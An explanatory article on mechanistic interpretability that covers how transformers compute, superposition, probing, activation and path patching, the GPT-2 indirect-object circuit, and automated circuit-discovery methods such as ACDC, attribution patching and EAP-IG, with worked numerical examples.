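# Explaining language models by observation and knockout experiments, and whether this can become general feature attribution

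## What it means to attribute a model's behaviour to its parts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance which parts of the network will matter when it names a capital city or refuses a request. Attribution is the attempt to find out afterwards, by dividing responsibility for something the model did among the things that could have produced it. When those things are internal parts of the network, attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute.

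Much like experimental biologists, researchers in this field notice a regularity in a model's behaviour, guess which parts produce it, and test the guess by switching those parts off or changing their values. Such experiments have explained some narrow behaviours, usually one at a time and with a good deal of manual work. Researchers disagree about whether the approach can become a general method that takes any input and any behaviour and identifies the internal causes and how much each contributes.

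### From text to a prediction

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called the embedding, for each one. That list is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers influence one another only through what they add to it. The stream holds a few hundred numbers at each position in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

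A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one position to another. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", a head at "in" can put most of its weight on "Colosseum", take part of what the stream holds there, and add a transformed version to the stream at "in". The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix to get a list typically four times as long, then applies a non-linear function to each entry, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of this list are the neurons. A second matrix converts them back to the size of the stream, and the MLP adds the result to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention heads as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming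 it and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

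Since every component only adds to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, it comes to this:

logits = (embedding + sum of all attention-head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head adds directly to the score of "Rome" without running an experiment. This method, called direct logit attribution, misses indirect effects. An early head may add nothing directly to the score and still be indispensable, because an MLP many layers later can retrieve the city only if the head has first moved information about the landmark to the right position. To capture such effects, a researcher has to change the head's output and let the rest of the model run.

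### Features, shared neurons and circuits

Engineers built models out of heads, layers and neurons, but an explanation may need different divisions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". To count something as a feature, Barez and colleagues require that its activation predict the presence of the concept and that changing it change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers, and measure its strength by how far the current activations point that way. The definition is still loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early.

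Many features do not have a neuron to themselves. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding that GPT-4 could produce short explanations capturing more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. This finding probably overstates how common polysemanticity is, since GPT-4 may have missed good explanations for some of the other neurons.

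Suppose two features share a layer of two neurons, whose activations may be positive or negative. French text produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) and legal text produces (−0.6, 0.8). Neuron 2 is high for both, so someone who watched only that neuron would call it polysemantic. But the two patterns are at right angles, so later layers can tell them apart perfectly. A French contract produces the sum of the two, (0.2, 1.4). Its projection onto the French direction is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1, the same as for French text alone, and its projection onto the legal direction is also 1. If an experimenter sets neuron 2 to zero, the French projection falls to 0.16 and the legal projection to −0.12, so the knockout disrupts both features instead of isolating one.

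If the same two neurons also represent a third feature, recipes, its direction must overlap with at least one of the others, because two dimensions have no room for a third direction at right angles to both. If recipes produce (−0.14, −0.99), an ordinary recipe measures about −0.7 on both the French and the legal direction, and a non-linear function that discards negative values can remove these readings. A French recipe is harder to handle, because its French reading drops from 1 to about 0.3. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with each other as a result. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the networks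 stored extra ones, since rare features seldom occur together.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. If the hypothesis is right, researchers must find the features before they can attribute behaviour to them. One way they try to find them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of candidate directions.

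A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Its nodes may be components or features, and its edges show where information flows. Some circuits are meant to reproduce the model's performance over a family of prompts, like the one in GPT-2 small that correctly names the recipient of a gift. Others describe how the model produces one output on one prompt. Attribution requires both identifying the parts involved and giving each a number for its contribution.

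### Inputs, training data and internal parts

Researchers trace a model's behaviour to its input, its training data or its internal parts. Input attribution scores the words of the prompt, for example to find which symptoms in a patient's description led the model to its diagnosis. Data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores internal parts such as heads, neurons and layers. The three developed in separate research communities with separate vocabularies, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that they are versions of one problem. Each looks for a function g that takes a model's output f(x) on one input x and returns a score for every candidate cause. The definitions differ only in the candidates, which may be the input elements x₁, x₂ and so on, the training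 examples, or the components c₁, c₂ and so on.

The techniques recur too. The most direct is removal, which means deleting a word from the prompt, retraining the model without a document, or disabling a head, and recording how the output changes. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as the same operation and points out that every removal requires either an extra run of the model or a new round of training. Gradient methods need less computation, because they use calculus to estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each candidate, and one or a few passes through the network cover all candidates together. A third family of methods removes many random subsets of the candidates, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores.

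Removing one part at a time can mislead when causes act in combination. Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem altered to remove the moral dilemma, so that one answer was plainly correct, and the model got it right only 8% of the time. SHAP, a standard input-attribution method, attributed the failures to the individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. Butler and colleagues' own method, which searches for interactions, found a joint effect of both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Using synonyms in all four places reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The Shapley value from game theory is one principled way to divide credit for such joint effects. It averages what a candidate adds to every possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each new candidate,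 so in practice researchers approximate the value, as SHAP does.

In this older literature, "feature attribution" usually means input attribution, where the features are words or pixels. General feature attribution concerns features inside the network, but problems with the older methods are a reason for caution about it too. Ferrando and colleagues review studies in which popular input-attribution methods disagreed with one another, and a proof that SHAP and a well-known gradient method can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave if its input changed.

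### The effect of one part

For internal parts, the basic measurement is a subtraction. Choose a prompt x and a measure M of the behaviour. Run the model normally, then run it again with the activation of part i replaced by some other value:

effect of part i = M(normal run on x) − M(same run, with the activation of part i replaced)

A knockout, or ablation, replaces a part's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a noisy copy of the input. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a different prompt that the experimenter chooses.

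The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", this could be the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". A knockout experiment can then replace each part's output with its average over unrelated text and measure how the difference changes.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference | Effect of the part |
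|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 | |
| Head A replaced | 12.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MLP B replaced | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Head C replaced | 15.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Head A accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points by which "Rome" leads. MLP B raises both cities equally, perhaps because it promotes place names in general, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. Head C works slightly against the right answer. Whether B "matters" depends on the choice of M, which is made before the experiment starts.

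Measured in probabilities, equal changes in logits can have very different effects. Counting only the two cities, a lead of 4 gives "Rome" a probability of 98%, and a lead of 1.5 gives it 82%, so head A seems to contribute 16 percentage points. Reducing the lead by another 2.5 lowers the probability to 27%, a loss of 55 points for the same change in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because components add to the stream, and their effects on the logit difference nearly add up too. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), partly because it can detect parts like head C. The logit difference can still mislead, because a replacement that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's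 and so improve the difference.

The effect of replacing several parts of a model together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. On a set of high-school history questions, Butler and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers contributed largely independently, while interactions between heads, mostly within the same layer, became more important in later layers. Measuring the effect of each head separately misses these interactions.

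### Four demands on a general method

General feature attribution has no agreed definition. A working definition is a method that assigns shares of any behaviour, on any input, to a model's internal features, without hand-picked prompts or a prior guess about the mechanism. Such a method must use the right units, be causally accurate, cover all inputs and behaviours, and be practical to run on the largest models.

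The right units each play a single role in the computation and together account for all of it. Neuron 2 in the example above does not qualify, because any share assigned to it covers both French and legal text. A direction that steers the model's behaviour may not qualify either. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. They also acknowledge that some units a network uses may have no natural description in human terms.

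Causal accuracy means that the scores match the effects of intervention. If a feature's share is 2.5, then removing it should lower the output by about 2.5, and the scores for several features should predict the effect of removing them all together. This is hard to check because removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can push a network into states it never enters in normal use.

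Present experiments are most obviously limited in how much they cover. Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching doesn't show how a model behaves outside the prompts tested. The behaviours studied are narrow too. A choice between "Rome" and "Paris" can be measured by subtracting one token's logit from the other's, but a tendency to flatter the user has no single pair of tokens to compare. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to explain.

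The number of runs needed for knockout experiments grows with the number of units. A model with 96 layers, as GPT-3 has, a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, and four neurons per layer for each of those numbers would have 3.84 million neurons. Knocking them out one at a time would take one extra run per neuron for a single prompt, and testing every pair would take more than seven trillion runs. Gradient methods avoid most of those runs by estimating their results, and Zhang and colleagues cite data attribution on language models of up to 52 billion parameters as a sign of how far such estimates can scale. These estimates may be less causally accurate than knockouts, since a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a knockout is usually a large one.

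## Why researchers start from observed behaviour and test with knockouts

Researchers can read every weight of a trained model, but the weights aren't labelled with what they do, and no theory predicts which mechanisms training will produce. Researchers therefore run experiments on the model to find out how it performs a task.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science". A neural network is a mathematical function, and mathematicians usually study functions by proving theorems. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know why a network generalises as it does, and they work as natural scientists do, by observing, conjecturing and trying to refute their conjectures. A physicist observes the weather and looks for equations that describe it, whereas an interpretability researcher has the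 equations from the start and needs experiments to find out what those equations do. Researchers posit features to explain what they observe, much as physicists posit subatomic particles. The approach depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

A researcher can record every activation in a network exactly, change one of them, and run the model again with everything else identical. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives this ability to intervene as the reason that networks, unlike the human brain, are open to rigorous causal study. Such interventions take little compute on small models. The open-source library TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda originally developed, can save, delete or replace activations while a model runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability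 for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the research that such tools support as a cycle, in which researchers respond to a failed test by revising either the hypothesis or the way they divided the network into parts.

Researchers usually start from behaviour because a model's internals alone don't show what a part is for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on the philosophy of neuroscience to argue that a part's role is its contribution to what the whole system does. Behaviour also narrows the possible mechanisms. Two algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs may fail in different ways on unusual ones, so a pattern of errors can help tell them apart.

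### Why observation was not enough

In much early research on language models, researchers read the models' activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text, such as each word's part of speech, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested the difference in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) using BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on from BERT's final activations, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion,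 BERT got about 94% of words right, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
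| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe could find where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, and far more than random deletion did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how important a property was for word prediction.

The result for phrases has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the point of deletion. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance can't prove that a model ignores the deleted information, since the model may have another copy of it or another way to reach the same answer. They recommend using probes to generate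 hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded in *Attention is not Explanation* that a map of attention weights doesn't identify the words responsible for a prediction, even though the model uses those weights to combine information from different words. They mainly studied recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes text in sequence. For one negative film review, a network put much of its attention on the word "waste", a plausible reason for its prediction, but a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", led to the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also changed the output very little, by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

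Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after disconnecting attention from the parts of the network that compute it, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to attend differently while making similar predictions, and could not move attention as far. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter.

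They argue that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of others doesn't refute it. But on three of the six tasks they examined, a network that gave every word equal weight did about as well as one with learned attention, so attention explains little there. The reply therefore supports treating attention as evidence, but not as sufficient evidence on its own. Later work on circuits still uses attention patterns to suggest what a head does, but more often tests this by intervening, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note.

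### A behaviour and its contrast prompts

The best-known example of the experimental method is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It tries to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model correctly answers "Mary", the indirect object. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

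Wang and colleagues first turned the observation into a measurable task. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, each one token long so that positions would line up across prompts. They measured the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. This measure compares just the two names. Among all possible next words, the right name had an average probability of only 49%.

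The researchers also had a hypothesis about what the model might be computing. A model can solve the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains.

To test which parts do this, the researchers needed contrast prompts, which keep most of a sentence but change the information being studied. They used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Alice", "Bob" and "Charlie", so that the grammar stayed the same but there was no single right answer. Changing the names in different ways would isolate other information. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such changes, adapted here to the example with Mary and John.

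| Change | Names in order | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | |
| Replace one name | Alice, John, John | Where the model represents which names occur |
| Repeat the other name | Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Repeat no name | Mary, John, Alice | Parts that depend on the repetition |
| Replace all names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the parts involved |

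Patching a part that responds the same way to both prompts has no effect, however important the part is. For example, if both prompts are in English and end in a name, patching will not find the parts that recognise English or raise the scores of names in general.

### Activation patching and path patching

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one head carries the information that Mary is the recipient. Activation patching takes three runs:

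1. Run the model on the original prompt, with the names Mary, John, John, and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt, with the names Mary, John, Mary, and record the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
3. Run the contrast prompt again, replacing the head's output with the saved one, and record the difference again.

If the difference is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the contrast prompt and 0 after patching, then patching the head has restored half of the original behaviour. The researcher repeats the third run for every head to find those with large effects.

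Patching also works in the other direction, from the contrast prompt into the original. Restoring a behaviour tests whether a part is sufficient for it, and breaking the behaviour tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, disrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back. If the model needs both heads, disrupting either breaks the behaviour, while restoring only one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

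Even a large effect doesn't show whether the patched head acts on the output directly or by way of other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It measures how much one head, the sender, directly affects a chosen receiver, which may be the final output or the input to a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and save all activations.
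2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the contrast prompt and the outputs of all other heads fixed at their original values. Let the MLPs compute as usual, and record the input that the receiver now gets.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it compute normally.

Because the other heads are fixed in the second step, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The resulting fall in the logit difference measures how important that connection is. Wang and colleagues averaged this fall over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

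### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked back from the output. Using path patching, they found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of these, which they called name movers, raised the score of the right name. At the last word of the prompt, the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on that name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, perhaps because this reduces the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

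Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Where a head attends depends on how a query, computed at the current position, compares with a key at each position up to that point. By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in GPT-2's layers 7 and 8 (numbered from 0). Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject of the sentence.

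These heads could be passing on the repeated name, its earlier position, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that changed one kind of information at a time. A simple sum approximated the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it matches the original prompt and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Position matters more than the name. With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Further patching showed that the position signal comes from earlier heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

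| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Detect the earlier "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Detect the repetition from the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
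| Name movers | 3 | Last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last word | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last word | Mostly copy names when the name movers are knocked out |

### Testing the circuit by knocking out the rest

If the circuit explains the behaviour, it should still produce that behaviour when the other heads are knocked out. Wang and colleagues tested this by knocking out every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at word positions where they had no assigned role. This left 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

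The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. They did not use zeros because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output, and zeros gave noisy results. An average over the original prompts would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect. They averaged within each template so the replacement kept the right grammatical information for its position.

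Their first test was faithfulness, which compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit, the gap was:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This tests only outputs, so a wrong explanation could pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness, and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's own activations.

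To illustrate the problem, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. Its performance gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so researchers comparing performance alone would have chosen the less complete circuit.

The second test, completeness, was meant to expose such omissions. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads K from both should affect both equally, and this score should stay small:

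|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and all the scores were small, while the simpler circuit did much worse on these checks. But a search that built damaging sets by adding one head at a time found some with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several classes and had no obvious common role, so the researchers could not tell from the failure what the circuit was missing. The simpler circuit scored about as badly under this search.

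The third test, minimality, is whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing a single head may have little effect if others do the same job, so Wang and colleagues first removed a set of other heads and then measured the effect of also removing the head being tested. For example, with three of the induction heads removed, removing the fourth lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, but some only narrowly. Two of the backup heads changed the difference by just 0.04, about 1% of the original.

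Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it less likely to answer "Mary". They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect, so adding a sentence was not itself the cause. This is good evidence that repetition matters, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. Their analysis also did not cover how the model processes these altered inputs, where the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well.

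### What remained unexplained, and what people had to supply

The largest gap concerns the MLPs. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, because only heads move information between words, and left all the MLPs working while testing the heads. Knocking out the first MLP made the model favour the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP did little harm, but knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The 87% figure therefore describes 26 heads together with MLPs whose role nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues also did not work out what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, or how the induction heads produce a position signal.

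"Interpretability in the Wild" includes only a preliminary analysis of the next larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again had direct effects on the output, but some of them attended to neither name in the sentence, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Even for GPT-2 small, the explanation covers only a narrow family of sentences, and later work found that the circuit varies with the form of the prompt.

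The procedure also depended on people at every stage. Someone had to notice and choose a behaviour that suited the method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) selected the same task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the templates vary in controlled ways. Wang and colleagues also had to design contrast prompts that removed the relevant information and little else, and choose a measure that compares two particular names. Different prompts or a different measure could have made different heads look important.

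Interpreting the results also took a hypothesis. Path patching identified the heads that matter, but Wang and colleagues inferred what those heads do from attention patterns and from tests designed for each class of head. They also had to decide which heads to include in the circuit. For the backup heads, they used a cutoff of 2% in effect size, which they describe as arbitrary.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Nanda patched every head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using the logit difference as their measure, they found only one of the three name movers. They found neither of the two duplicate-token heads when the contrast prompt swapped one name for another, and one of them when they used random noise instead of the swap. All the detected heads belonged to the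 known circuit, but the sweep missed much of it, and Zhang and Nanda concluded that both path patching and extensive manual inspection had been necessary. A general method would have to find the missing heads without that inspection, and would have to work for behaviours for which nobody has written matched prompts.

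## The view that knockouts can be automated and approximated at scale

Wang and colleagues had to inspect GPT-2 small head by head to explain how it completes one kind of sentence. Some researchers conclude that this was the right kind of evidence and that the only problem was the labour. They think interventions show what causes a model's behaviour, and that the remaining work is to make them fast enough to cover every part of a large model and to let software choose which ones to run. These researchers include Arthur Conmy, Aaquib Syed, János Kramár and Neel Nanda, who have developed faster methods, and Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped build a benchmark for comparing them.

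*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates one time-consuming step of the process that Wang and colleagues followed. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, a way to measure it and the units to study. An algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) then uses patching experiments to remove the components and connections the behaviour does not need.

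### Searching for a circuit automatically

ACDC treats the model as a graph, with a connection from each component to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream. The user supplies prompts, matching contrast prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with every connection in place, and go through the components in order from the output back to the input.
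2. For one connection into the current component, replace the value it carries with its value on the contrast prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the full model. If the increase is below τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every other connection into that component, and then move on to the next component.

The connections left at the end are the circuit. ACDC measures the distance between predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Because the KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, the user does not have to choose a wrong answer for comparison, as the logit difference requires. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and earlier removals have already produced a divergence of 0.20. ACDC removes the next connection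 if doing so raises the divergence to only 0.22, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. Each test therefore depends on what the algorithm has already removed, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments the order of testing affected the result.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the 68 included all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC was less reliable in other tests. On Wang and colleagues' task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros but did poorly when they came from contrast inputs.

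The compute needed for the search grows with the number of connections, because each one needs its own test. GPT-2 small has only 157 components, counting the embedding, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections. There are so many because every component can feed all the later ones, and each head has separate inputs for its query, its key and the content it copies. Doubling the number of layers would roughly quadruple the connections and double the compute for each run, so the search would need about eight times as much compute.

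### Estimating every effect at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the results of patching instead of measuring them one by one. Let M(a) be the measure of behaviour when some part has activation a and everything after it computes as usual. Patching replaces a with a′, the part's value on the contrast prompt. If M were a straight line between the two, the change in M would be the change in the activation multiplied by the slope:

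M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

The left side is the part's effect, as defined earlier, with the sign reversed. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. If a head's output changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9), and the slopes are 2.0 and −1.0, the estimated change is (−0.8 × 2.0) + (0.4 × −1.0) = −2.0.

Three passes through the network supply these numbers for every part:

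1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save all activations.
3. Starting from the output of the first run, work backwards through the network with the chain rule of calculus, and save the slope of M with respect to every activation.

The backward pass is the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, and it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The whole method therefore takes about as much as four forward passes, regardless of the number of parts. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, making attribution patching about 30,000 times faster. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch whole layers and then split up only the important ones.

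Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real patching or stricter tests. He found its estimates decent for small activations, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at one position.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same formula to score connections and kept those with the largest scores. They called this edge attribution patching (EAP). Across three tasks with circuits that people had already worked out, EAP separated the circuit's connections from the rest better than ACDC overall, although ACDC did better on one of the tasks. (Syed and colleagues describe ACDC's cost as growing exponentially with the number of components. As it tests each connection once, the growth is closer to quadratic.)

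EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On a Python documentation completion task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching and were typically about double the true effects. Inaccurate scores can still rank the important connections near the top, which is enough for finding a circuit. General feature attribution also has to measure how much each part contributed, and these scores would be too inaccurate for that.

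### Repairing the estimate with integrated gradients

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at the starting point differs from the slope over the rest of the change. For example, the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), rises from near 0 to near 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Moving z from 4 to −4 takes the output from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.96. But the slope at z = 4 is only 0.0177, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0177 = −0.14, about a seventh of the true change.

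The approximation can also overestimate an effect. The curve is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 0.25. Moving from there to −4 gives an estimate of −1.0, about twice the true change of −0.48. Syed and colleagues found that curves of this second kind were responsible for their most inflated scores.

Integrated gradients, a technique from input attribution, averages the slope at several points along the way. For the move from 4 to −4, five evenly spaced points are enough:

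| z | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.018 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 0.214 |
| −0.8 | 0.214 |
| −2.4 | 0.076 |
| Average | 0.120 |

Multiplying the average by −8 gives −0.957, compared with a true change of −0.964. With more points, the estimate approaches the true change, because integrating a function's slope gives its total change.

Hanna and colleagues combined integrated gradients with EAP as EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the original and contrast prompts in five different proportions, calculate the gradients for each blend, and average them. This takes about five times as long as EAP. The result is still an estimate, because blending the prompts changes all the activations together, whereas a patch changes one. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence. EAP doesn't, because the divergence is at its minimum on the unmodified prompt, so its slope there is zero and every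 connection would get a score of zero.

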